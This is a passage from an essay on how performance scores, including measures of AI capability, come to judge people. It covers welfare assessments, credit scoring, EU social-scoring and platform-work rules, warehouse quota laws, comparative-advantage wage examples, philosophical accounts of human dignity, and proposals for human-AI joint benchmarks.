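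Someone who can't walk more than 200 metres without stopping because of significant discomfort or exhaustion gets six points. Someone who can't stay at a workstation for more than 30 minutes, whether sitting or standing, gets nine. A claimant with both problems reaches 15, but anyone with only one of them has to score on something else to reach 15. This is commensuration, because points for a bad hip and for a fear of meeting strangers are added to the same total.

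The assessment includes something like reliability. A person who can walk 50 metres once, but can't do it repeatedly within a reasonable time, may get the full 15 points. Researchers similarly test AI agents with repeated runs, but the British government applied the idea to people years earlier.

The points also differ from a benchmark score because claimants get more of them for being less able, and a high total brings support instead of a bonus. The standard is what a job might require of a person, such as staying at a desk for an hour, not how a machine performs. People can reasonably object that a checklist misses pain that comes and goes, or that an assessor didn't listen. Like the complaint about the nurse's response times, these objections don't depend on AI.

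### When a score looks deserved

Banks, insurers and websites also score people. Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, in *The Ordinal Society* (2024), argue that constant scoring is changing people's sense of merit and personal worth. Digital technology records much of what people do, and institutions use these records to rank people and offer them different terms. Because the records seem to reflect people's own behaviour, people seem to deserve the terms they get, good or bad. For people who score well, what is convenient also seems morally right, while the results for people who score badly are harsher but "no less moralized".

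Credit shows how this could work. Suppose two people each borrow $10,000 for a year. One has a high score and pays 6% interest, or $600. The other has a low score because she missed some payments while she was ill, and pays 20%, or $2,000. The extra $1,400 makes her more likely to miss another payment, which would lower her score again. A lender who sees only her record may conclude that she is careless, although the higher interest caused part of that record.

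Fourcade and Healy call the advantage of a good digital record "eigencapital". The sociologist Nitsan Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, takes this to mean a single ranking. She doubts that one is coming, because a credit card company and a university want to know different things about people, and she sees little evidence of one outside China. Fourcade and Healy reply that they never predicted one score for everybody, and that even China has several social credit systems. Greta Krippner, another contributor to the symposium, points out that insurers still set prices largely by group traits such as age and marital status. This objection is more damaging, because a driver who pays more for being 19 is unlikely to think she deserves it.

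*Every Relevant Detail*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, finds the book largely persuasive but asks what is wrong with ranking. The trouble could be the inequality itself or the loss of spontaneity when people try to live by a score. Some rankings aren't unjust, since nobody has a right to be as romantically desirable as everyone else. A computer system that reproduces racial inequality is unjust for the same reason as a clerk who does so by hand.

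A credit score estimates whether someone will repay a loan, and lenders cared about reliability in this everyday sense long before computers. *The Ordinal Society* is therefore poor evidence that measures of AI come to be applied to people. But it suggests how a score of any origin could turn into a judgement of the person, which is the step missing from Grover's argument. This could happen with a measure taken from AI if people came to see a low score as a result of laziness.

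### What the EU bans

The European Union has banned some uses of AI for social scoring since February 2025. According to FPF, which draws on the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers selling or using an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The ban covers companies as well as governments, and it still applies when a human makes the final decision if the score plays a large enough part.

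A welfare agency would break the ban if it used AI to estimate fraud risk from the nationality of a claimant's spouse. A bank may still use AI to judge from relevant financial data whether someone can repay a loan, though other rules apply to such systems. Car insurers may adjust prices for how a customer drives if the change is proportionate to the risk. Passengers' ratings of drivers are also outside the ban unless an AI system analyses them together with other data in a way that meets the ban's other conditions. FPF knew of no enforcement action under the ban.

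A scheme like Robodebt might not count as social scoring in Europe, because Robodebt applied simple arithmetic to people's incomes, which are plainly relevant to their benefits. Such a scheme could still be illegal for other reasons, as Robodebt was.

The ban doesn't depend on whether a standard came from machines. Suppose a public college admitted only applicants who beat a particular AI model on its entrance exam. This would be a clear case of transfer, but it might not break the ban, because the college would be using a single test for a purpose related to education. The ban is more relevant when a score from one setting is used in an unrelated one. The guidelines list workplace performance among the unrelated facts that a welfare agency must not use to estimate fraud risk. If a warehouse passed its pickers' hourly rates to a benefits office, and the office's AI system rated slow pickers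 as more likely to commit fraud, the ban could well apply.

### The energy it takes to "train a human"

The way people talk provides some evidence that measures of AI performance are also applied to people outside work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that he was asked about the energy needed to train large AI models. He replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He mentioned 20 years of life and the food a person eats in that time, and then the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

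Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, replied that he didn't want a world in which "we equate a piece of technology to a human being", as *Altman Dismisses Fake AI Water Concerns* reports. The journalist Matteo Wong criticised the comparison at greater length in an Atlantic article, which appears in Kritik Bakış's *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026). Wong thinks the comparison puts people and machines on equal terms, and that Altman made it deliberately, since he said almost the same thing to Forbes India. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had made a similar analogy a week earlier. Wong thinks AI companies either believe their products are comparable to people or find it useful for investors to think so, and he finds both possibilities alarming.

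Altman's comparison can be read more charitably in light of the question he had been asked. Critics often count the energy used to train a model, and he was pointing out that human expertise also takes a lot of energy to develop. He went on to say that the fair comparison is the energy needed to answer a question once training is done, and that AI had "probably" caught up with humans by that measure. He also accepted that AI's total energy use is a fair concern. On this reading, he was comparing the energy it takes to get an answer from a person or an AI, not judging what people are worth.

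Even the narrower comparison depends on how long a person takes to answer the question. Altman said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, though the figure predates OpenAI's later models. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses that much energy in about a minute. The brain of a person who needs ten minutes to work out the answer uses around ten times as much energy as the query, while that of a person who already knows it and replies in five seconds uses less than a tenth as much. Wong's claim that the brain is more efficient than AI models concerns simple queries, so he and Altman could both be right.

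But asking ChatGPT instead of a person doesn't save the energy her brain would have used, because she goes on living and thinking about something else. The best reason to dislike the remark about training is that it counts her meals as energy used to produce answers, which makes sense only if one ignores every other reason for feeding her. A data centre uses electricity to produce a model, but parents don't normally feed a child to produce answers. Whether output could ever show what a person is worth is a separate question, and Altman may not have meant to raise it.

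At most, the remark is evidence of how some leaders of AI companies find it natural to talk. No one lost a benefit or a vote because of it. The word "train" isn't evidence that machine standards are spreading, since people spoke of training nurses and soldiers long before they spoke of training models.

### Why the case is weaker than at work

None of the public bodies discussed here ranked people against an AI system. They scored people on debt, fraud or disability, using standards that people had devised to judge one another. The evidence that measures of AI performance are being used to judge people is much stronger in workplaces, with examples such as Amazon's token ranking and Shopify's hiring rule, though most of it comes from a few technology companies.

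This difference isn't surprising. Employers have an obvious reason to compare workers with AI systems that may be able to do the same work, but an official deciding whether a sick man should get a benefit isn't choosing between him and a machine.

States sometimes judge people by what they can contribute to the economy. In *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, Fourcade (2021) notes that valuable skills, money to invest and not depending on welfare have become essential criteria for citizenship in some countries. She thinks this ties merit more closely to market worth. Points systems can also make decisions fairer, and Canada adopted one for immigrants as part of an effort to end racial discrimination. Fourcade accepts that the reach of such scores is far from complete, and that how much they matter to the people who receive them is an empirical question.

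AI could affect these decisions through the labour market. Suppose an immigration office gives translators extra points because employers can't find enough of them. AI then takes over much of the work, the vacancies disappear and the office withdraws the points. An applicant who translates as well as ever may now be refused a visa. If the office looked only at vacancies, it was still applying its old standard. It would be transfer if the office had tested her against an AI model and refused her because the model did better.

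## Does output show what a person is worth?

A translator who is refused a visa because of AI may take the refusal as a verdict on her, and other people may too. Getting from her output to that verdict takes four premises:

- A measure records what a person produces.
- What she produces fixes her economic value.
- Her economic value earns her esteem.
- The esteem people earn matches their moral worth.

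If all four were true, a low enough score would show that someone matters less as a person.

### What the measure records

The nurses' response times left out most of their work, and some valuable work is even harder to see because it appears only in what others produce. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy that includes people who are good at tasks but bad at coordination, and people who are poor at every task but coordinate well. As AI improves, the first group lose their jobs, while the coordinators join teams of AI systems and make them more productive. An employer who had ranked everyone by individual output would have kept the wrong people. The model's numbers are invented, and both groups' wages fall in this example, but the example shows that individual output can be a bad guide to what an employer needs.

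*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI takes over measurable work more easily, which leaves people with physical tasks and tasks that are hard to measure. If so, scores will cover less and less of what employers want people for. The paper describes even this human advantage as provisional, because AI is also getting better at measuring things.

### Two visits an hour

Even if a measure recorded everything a person produced, her economic value would still depend on what else could produce the same work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two AI agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. The models are now old, and the savings depend on the agents' work being good enough. If it were, people would face pressure to charge less even though their own output hadn't changed.

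Even if an AI system is better than workers at everything, an employer shouldn't necessarily replace them, because they may still have a comparative advantage in some tasks. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less of other work to do it than anyone else would.

Suppose that in an hour, an AI system can write ten reports or handle five client visits, and a person can write one report or handle two visits. The AI system could write two reports in the time it takes to handle one visit, while the person could write only half a report in the time she takes, so she has the comparative advantage in visits.

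Suppose an office has to make 16 visits and has eight hours of computing time and eight hours of the person's time. If the AI system makes the visits, it spends 3.2 hours on them and writes 48 reports in the other 4.8. The person writes eight, for a total of 56. If she makes all the visits instead, the AI system can spend the whole day on reports and write 80. The office gets 24 more reports this way, even though she is slower at visits than the AI system.

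This settles who should do what, but the most she can earn depends on the price of computing time. The AI system needs 12 minutes for a visit, so each hour she spends on visits saves 24 minutes of computing time. If computing time costs $50 an hour, it makes sense to pay her up to $20 an hour. If it costs $1, the limit is 40 cents. She should make the visits in either case, but she can't live on 40 cents an hour. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same objection to people who find the theory reassuring, pointing out that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet, although the theory applies to them as well.

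*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy production is probably an example. If visits were a bottleneck and clients came to need thousands a day, the AI system would have to make most of them, even though its comparative advantage is in reports. The person could still make visits, and her pay would equal the value of the computing time she saved. People might keep doing work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality, but only while their wages were below the cost of automating it.

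In Restrepo's model, total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Some workers could still lose a lot. Nearly all income would go to the owners of computing power, and the share paid as wages would shrink towards zero.

### When comparative advantage stops protecting people

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that the protection can survive very cheap computing, though many people expect otherwise. He reasons that using AI for a visit means giving up whatever else it could have done with the time. As AI makes society richer, people want more of its best work, so its time stays valuable. Restrepo's model partly supports him, since the price of computing levels off above zero. Smith's argument fails if the owners of AI run out of better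 uses for it. AI could then make the visits in time that would otherwise be wasted, and the office would have no reason to pay a person to make them.

AI could also come to need less computing time for each visit. Suppose it could handle 50 visits an hour but still write only ten reports. It could then write only a fifth of a report in the time it takes to handle a visit, so the person's comparative advantage would switch to reports. By writing one report an hour, she would save six minutes of computing time. If computing time still cost $50 an hour, her maximum wage would fall from $20 to $5.

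Smith himself worries more about energy and land, which people and AI both need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it did not save them once cars arrived and people found better uses for the land and time horses took up. Smith therefore favours legal limits on data centres. Restrepo's zone without AI has the same weakness, because its workers would compete with AI companies for scarce land and energy. However, Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

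A person can lose work because of the tasks that come before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that giving AI a step in a job can be cheapest no matter how large a person's advantage at that step alone. For example, if an AI system plans each visit and writes it up afterwards, briefing a person for the visit and collecting her notes might take more time than she saves.

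Visits that involve lifting or examining someone may be safer from automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds to Restrepo's model the observation that machines often need far more computing power for movement and perception than for mathematics. If the difference is large enough, people could keep physical jobs for a long time.

In every version of the example where the person makes visits, she makes two an hour, as well as she ever did. But her maximum wage can be $20 or 40 cents, depending on the version, so output doesn't determine economic value.

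### Does pay earn esteem?

People tend to admire well-paid occupations. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that scarcity, not employment itself, sustains both high wages and an occupation's status. On this view, translators could all keep their jobs and still lose status, because clients could easily get a translation elsewhere.

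The political philosopher Michael Sandel argues in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that successful people give themselves too much credit, because they didn't choose their talents or choose to live in a society that happens to pay for them. Sandel also distinguishes what the market pays for work from what the work contributes. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher earns far more when he starts making methamphetamine, but few people would say he contributes more.

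The argument about luck may be too broad, because we admire a great pianist without asking how she came by her talent. The argument about contribution is stronger, and the office example supports it. If cheaper computing cuts the person's wage from $20 to 40 cents, her clients still get the same visits, so it would be strange to say she deserved fifty times as much esteem before the cut.

Sandel wants people to keep esteeming useful work. He thinks most people want both an income and recognition for what they contribute, and that citizens should debate which contributions matter instead of leaving this to the market. AI is a harder problem for him because income alone wouldn't solve it. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing power through a universal payment, but that wouldn't show anyone that her work was useful.

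### Shame in front of machines

People can also apply the argument to themselves. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), the German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders described "Promethean shame", named after Prometheus, who gave humans fire in Greek myth. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* explains it as the shame people feel when they compare themselves with the achievements of modern technology. Anders thought people had become embarrassed by how badly their bodies compared with their products, and even by having been born instead of manufactured.

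Anders's book first came out in English in 2025. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, admires it but objects, from a Marxist point of view, that Anders blames machines for something capitalism may have caused. Anders believed that workers longed to overcome their physical limits to meet the demands of production. A worker paid by the piece has an obvious reason to want faster hands, but she might not want them if she owned the machine.

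Anders offers a philosophical interpretation, not a survey, and he may have exaggerated how common this shame is. Santoro and Monin found that reading about AI led people to value distinctively human qualities more, which looks more like pride than shame. But his idea explains why some comparisons hurt more than others. Hardly anyone is ashamed of being slower than a car, because people don't think of themselves as a means of transport. But a translator who has been proud of her accuracy for 30 years already judges herself by the standard on which the machine beats her. Her shame is reasonable if it means only that her translations are no longer the best available, but she is mistaken if she concludes that she matters less.

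### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argued that anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while anything with dignity has no equivalent. He listed skill and diligence at work among the things that have a market price. Kant could therefore accept that an AI system can replace a person's visits, and that cheap computing lowers the visits' price. He would deny that anything could replace the person, or that her dignity falls with her wage.

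Kant based dignity on the capacity to govern oneself by moral reasons, not on output. This seems to leave out some people with severe cognitive disabilities. The philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who can't speak and needs help with almost everything she does. Kittay objects to theories that make moral standing depend on mental abilities, including those of Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan. A test of reasoning would exclude Sesha, as would a test of output.

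Kittay bases equal standing on relationships instead. Everyone is "some mother's child", meaning that nobody survives infancy without somebody's care. McMahan can reply that this relationship gives parents special reasons to care for their own child, but doesn't explain why strangers should regard the child as an equal. Kittay answers that strangers can't respect a mother's care while treating her child as less than a person. That is a good reason for strangers to take the child seriously, though it may not explain everything they owe the child for the child's own sake.

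The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, warns that treating the two as too similar could lead to a view in which "people are valued based on the work they can perform." It bases human dignity on being created in the image of God, so an unconscious person has as much dignity as anyone else. It also raises the concern that AI will reduce the economic value of human labour, and says that lives are valuable "independent of their economic output". In 2026 Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of an encyclical, a major papal letter, which he signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII wrote about the condition of workers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

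Kittay and Kant disagree about what moral worth rests on, and someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept the Vatican's foundation for it, but all three reject the step from esteem to moral worth. A person who thought moral worth depended on output could reject all their starting points, but he would have to accept some strange conclusions. A baby, who produces nothing, would matter less than anyone with a job. If he measured output by its market price, a translator would matter half as much once the price of translation halved. In the office example, an AI system that writes ten reports an hour would matter ten times as much as a person who writes one. Most people who are impressed by productivity would reject the last conclusion, which suggests they don't think moral worth comes from output.

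A different defence of people points to abilities that machines lack. *Responding to the challenge of AI* (2025), an article in the International Labour Review, argues that employers have concentrated on functional intelligence, the ability to get results, and that people will look like "flawed biological machines" if that is the only standard. It recommends cultivating other kinds of intelligence, including the ability to create values and question old assumptions, and says that AI can't match people at these. *Antiqua et Nova* also lists things it says AI can't do, such as moral discernment.

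Focusing on what people do better than machines may be good advice for organising work, but it is a risky basis for equal worth. If people matter because they are more creative than machines, their standing depends on how creative the next AI system is, and less creative people already have less of it. The dignity the Vatican describes doesn't depend on its list of human abilities, so people would keep it even if AI could do everything on the list.

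### In defence of measured merit

Organisations can have good reason to measure output even if it doesn't show a person's moral worth. Without such measures, managers in many of them would reward their friends. In 1997 the Swedish scientists Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold compared reviewers' ratings of applicants for medical research fellowships with the applicants' publication records. A woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get the same rating for competence, and applicants with links to a reviewer also did better. Publication records are a crude measure of a scientist, but Wennerås and Wold needed them to show that the reviewers were being unfair. A packer whose supervisor dislikes her may have similar reasons to want an accurate count of her work.

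Rewarding good work doesn't imply that the people who do it matter more. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is admiration for someone's character or achievements, and some people deserve more of it than others. Recognition respect means taking proper account of someone's being a person, and it doesn't depend on how well they have done. A patient can choose the surgeon with the best results and still think the worst surgeon in the hospital has the same right to a fair trial as anyone else.

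Many people also get part of their self-respect from doing useful work well, and it would be condescending to tell them that their results don't matter. *Antiqua et Nova* itself calls work a path to personal growth. Restrepo ends his paper with this problem, writing that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the economy he describes.

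The contrast is less sharp for any one person. If a particular accountant retired today, the effect on the economy would be negligible, but she can still be proud of her work because her clients depend on her. If AI came to serve them better and more cheaply, they might stop depending on her. She would then lose something that mattered to her, and hearing that she had the same moral worth as before wouldn't comfort her much.

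### Equal worth in principle

A society can consistently believe that everyone has equal moral worth while some of its institutions judge people only by scores. Sports leagues do this without harming anyone's standing. The trouble starts when everything important depends on scores. Elections count each vote once, however productive the voter is, and a good emergency department treats people by urgency of need. If votes and treatment also depended on output, the constitution might still affirm equal worth, but this would make no practical difference to anyone with a low score.

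Institutions can come closer to treating output as a measure of a person's worth, without intending to, by letting one score affect many parts of life. Where health insurance and the right to stay in a country depend on having a job, someone can lose both because of an employer's ranking, as some of the Meta employees who had taken leave feared. People may also start judging themselves by the ranking, which would be a case of value capture.

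Anders disagreed with his father, the psychologist William Stern, about what had reduced people to things. Stern, still best known for his work on IQ, had tried to defend the idea of the person against a psychology that dismissed it. According to Dawsey, he believed the cause was a flawed scientific view. Anders, writing after the Holocaust, thought it was the "way humans actually treat humans". If Anders was right, every school in a society could teach the correct doctrine, and people could still learn a different one from how they were treated in offices and hospitals.

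An institution that relies on a score isn't necessarily denying anyone's worth. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients who need it. If it uses a score to choose the patient whom treatment is more likely to save, it can still regard both lives as equally important. *Antiqua et Nova* objects to a different practice, choosing whom to treat mainly by economic or efficiency metrics. If both patients had the same chance of survival and the hospital gave the bed to the one who earned more, it would be treating economic value as moral worth.

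## What keeps a measure of performance within its limits?

Employers often have little reason to limit the use of a score to one decision, so lawmakers and unions have tried to make them. Some researchers want to change how AI is tested. Most of these remedies are new, and there is much less evidence about their effects than about their requirements.

### Quotas on paper

California's warehouse quota law, which took effect in January 2022, covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across several. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and any penalty for falling short. According to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report*, a quota is unlawful if it prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, walking to or using the toilet,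 or following safety rules. Employers can't punish workers for missing such a quota.

Suppose a packer has to average 300 boxes an hour over eight paid hours, and spends 30 minutes of that time on rest breaks and trips to the toilet. She has to pack 2,400 boxes in seven and a half hours, or 320 an hour while she is working. If she can't pack more than 310 an hour without breaking a safety rule, the quota is unlawful. A quota of 290 would be lawful, because she would need to pack only about 309 an hour. The law protects her breaks but still lets her employer require a pace close to the fastest she can safely work.

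New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since 2023, has similar rules. Workers in both states can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. In New York they can also ask for combined data on colleagues who do similar work at the same site, which helps a worker whose employer ranks her against them.

California's officials spent much of the first year finding out who had quotas. They wrote to 1,105 employers and got 361 replies, then visited 654 workplaces and made 550 requests for documents. They also received 168 reports of violations, of which 93 alleged that a quota conflicted with safety rules and 87 alleged that it kept people from using the toilet, with some reports alleging both.

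In 2024, California fined Amazon $5,901,700 over two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands (Insurance Journal, 2024). The violation was that Amazon hadn't given thousands of employees written descriptions of their quotas, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. Officials also alleged that Amazon had worked people so hard that it endangered them (Fortune, 2024), but the fine was for the failure to disclose quotas. The Labor Commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, said her office had given employers a chance to correct their practices, but that Amazon "declined to engage". She expected to defend the fine at an appeal hearing (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

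Amazon ranks workers against one another each week, so nobody knows the cut-off for a warning until the week is over. This makes the system hard to fit into a disclosure law. A packer could learn that last week's cut-off was 212 boxes an hour without knowing what she needs this week. García-Brower called this peer-to-peer system "exactly the kind of system" the law was supposed to prevent.

The fine and the inspections show that the state enforces the law, but not that anyone packs more slowly or gets injured less often as a result. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing single-warehouse firms that have slightly more than 100 workers with those that have slightly fewer. If injuries fell after 2022 only at the larger firms, the law would be a likely cause.

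### Who makes the decision

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, focuses on what companies do with a score. It applies to platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise paid work through an app. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must answer within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

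The directive also bars a platform's software from processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while she isn't working or offering to work, and trying to predict whether she will join a union. It also bars the software from inferring things like her health, ethnicity or religion.

Speed and customer ratings aren't on this list. A platform can keep using them if it tells workers which factors count and how much. It also must not put "undue pressure" on workers who have, or should have, employee status. The directive doesn't define the phrase, so courts will probably have to.

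Uber's case shows why human review could matter. The company could automatically suspend drivers' accounts if their customer ratings were low, and drivers could lose their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for this, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority relied on an older EU data law that already restricted fully automated decisions, and Uber said it would appeal. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, so even drivers who lost their accounts at the end of that period waited more than three years for the ruling.

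Automated suspensions are often mistaken. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. A careful reviewer might have caught many of these errors, but a reviewer who gets 240 cases in an eight-hour shift has only two minutes for each. If her screen shows only a rating and a threshold, she will usually do what the software would have done. The directive requires enough staff for effective oversight. To check whether a platform complies, a regulator could count how often its reviewers overturn suspensions that later prove wrong.

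Having a person make the final decision also doesn't correct a score that counts the wrong things. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. The Meta employees who took leave make a similar complaint. A manager who received such a score without knowing how the software treated absences could make an unfair decision in good faith.

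EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. Germany had published no draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026). The Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour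 laws. It is therefore too early to say whether the directive works.

### Ordinary employers

The EU's AI Act covers workers whom the Platform Work Directive doesn't, such as warehouse pickers and software engineers whose employers aren't platforms. It treats AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to assign tasks based on their behaviour or traits, or to evaluate their performance. Employers must tell workers before using such a system and appoint trained people to oversee it. Developers must state the system's accuracy, which is a capability metric for the software that judges workers.

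These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Even once they apply, a program that only counts scans and applies a rule written by a manager may not qualify as AI. Much of the software that times warehouse workers could work this way.

In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 7, that would have stopped ordinary employers, too, from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools.

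Unions can negotiate such limits without waiting for a law. The Teamsters union's national contract with UPS bars the delivery company from firing a driver solely on the basis of GPS data unless the driver has been dishonest. UPS can still collect the data and use it alongside other evidence. The clause protects a driver when the only evidence against him is a long stop in the GPS data, but a manager who wants to fire him can look for another reason, so it is hard to know how many jobs the clause has saved. A driver who thinks UPS has broken the contract can file a grievance with the union's help, which is easier than bringing a lawsuit alone.

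### Testing people and AI together

These rules all limit what an employer can do with a measure. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose changing the measures that developers compete on. In their "centaur evaluations", people and AI would solve tasks together, which would give developers a reason to build systems that help people, not just systems that can replace them.

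*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* outlines a first experiment. Researchers would give real problems from software projects to people working alone, AI working alone, and people and AI working together, either live or in turns. They would also test the participants without AI before and after, to see whether working with it had improved their own skills.

The AI system that scores highest on its own may not be the best one for a person to work with. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time, but its errors are so unpredictable that a person never knows when to overrule it. The person and system together are then also right 90% of the time. A second system is right only 85% of the time, so an ordinary benchmark would rank it lower, but all its errors concern one recognisable kind of case. If a person takes over those cases and gets four out of five right, the two together are right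 97% of the time (85% + 12%).

Centaur evaluations, which test people working with AI, are slow and expensive, and the results depend on how good the participants are at working with AI. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* therefore recommends finding a way to measure that skill early on. This is sensible research, but an employer could use the measure too. Suppose an AI system scores 85% alone, 90% with one employee and 83% with another. The employer could cite the 83% as a reason to dismiss the second employee, even if she had just had less training. Grover's timeline includes a period in which people must show what they add to AI, and a centaur evaluation could be used to measure that.

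### Asking workers what to improve

Most benchmarks average the scores on all their questions, as if each question mattered equally. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask how a designer should weight the questions, given that developers will train their systems to score well. In the simplest version of their model, with one question and one way to improve at it, the best weight is:

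weight = wx ÷ (x + rs)

Here *w* is how much society values improvement, *x* is how easily training produces it, *s* is how much the score varies by chance, and *r* is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. If *w* is 4, *x* is 3, and *r* and *s* are both 1, the weight is 12 ÷ 4, or 3. If *s* rises to 9, the weight falls to 12 ÷ 12, or 1. A cautious developer won't invest much in a score that depends largely on luck, so a heavy weight on it achieves less.

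To estimate *w*, Haupt and colleagues used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to automate and where they wanted people to stay involved. They used a language model to match benchmark questions to kinds of work. By one ranking, only 6% of the questions' combined weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. More than a quarter fell on valued activities where they wanted little or no AI. For each of the 52 maths questions in the comparison, at least one general-knowledge question matched workers' wishes better.

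Haupt and colleagues offer this as a way to audit benchmarks and don't provide a finished set of weights. They also studied much smaller models than the leading ones, and they acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out those of customers, students and others. A nurse might want AI to take over her notes but not her conversations with patients, while her patients might prefer that it help with something else.

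Tests of AI working alone would still be necessary. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* notes, for example, that regulators need to know whether self-driving cars are safe without human help. It recommends cheap solo tests for early screening, simulated users while developers refine a system, and real participants when it is close to release. Workers need solo tests too. A union negotiating over translators' jobs would be in a weak position if it knew how well translators did with AI but not how well AI did alone.

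### What the remedies leave alone

Winner would probably expect quota laws to prevent the worst demands without weakening the belief that faster is better. Disclosing quotas might even strengthen that belief. A packer who once had only a vague idea of her target now has an exact number to think about all day, and Nguyen says exact numbers can capture people's values.

Human review comes closer to addressing Winner's worry about institutions that give people nowhere to raise an objection. It lets a driver explain that her rating fell because she refused to speed, though this helps only if the reviewer may put safety above the rating. Asking workers what AI should improve goes further, because it restores the usual order of choosing an aim before a tool. But it depends on developers accepting the resulting weights, which they are not obliged to do.

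Borgmann wanted people to keep up activities they value for more than the result, so a benchmark that scores the result more accurately would not address his concern. The directive's ban on processing private conversations does a little more to protect those activities. The directive also requires platforms to let workers contact one another without being monitored, so couriers who have never met can talk about the job, or anything else, without affecting their scores.

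When good work goes unmeasured, managers can cut it without noticing. California addresses this in hospitals by requiring at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. This ratio is also a number, but it limits the hospital and leaves each nurse free to decide how long to sit with a frightened patient.
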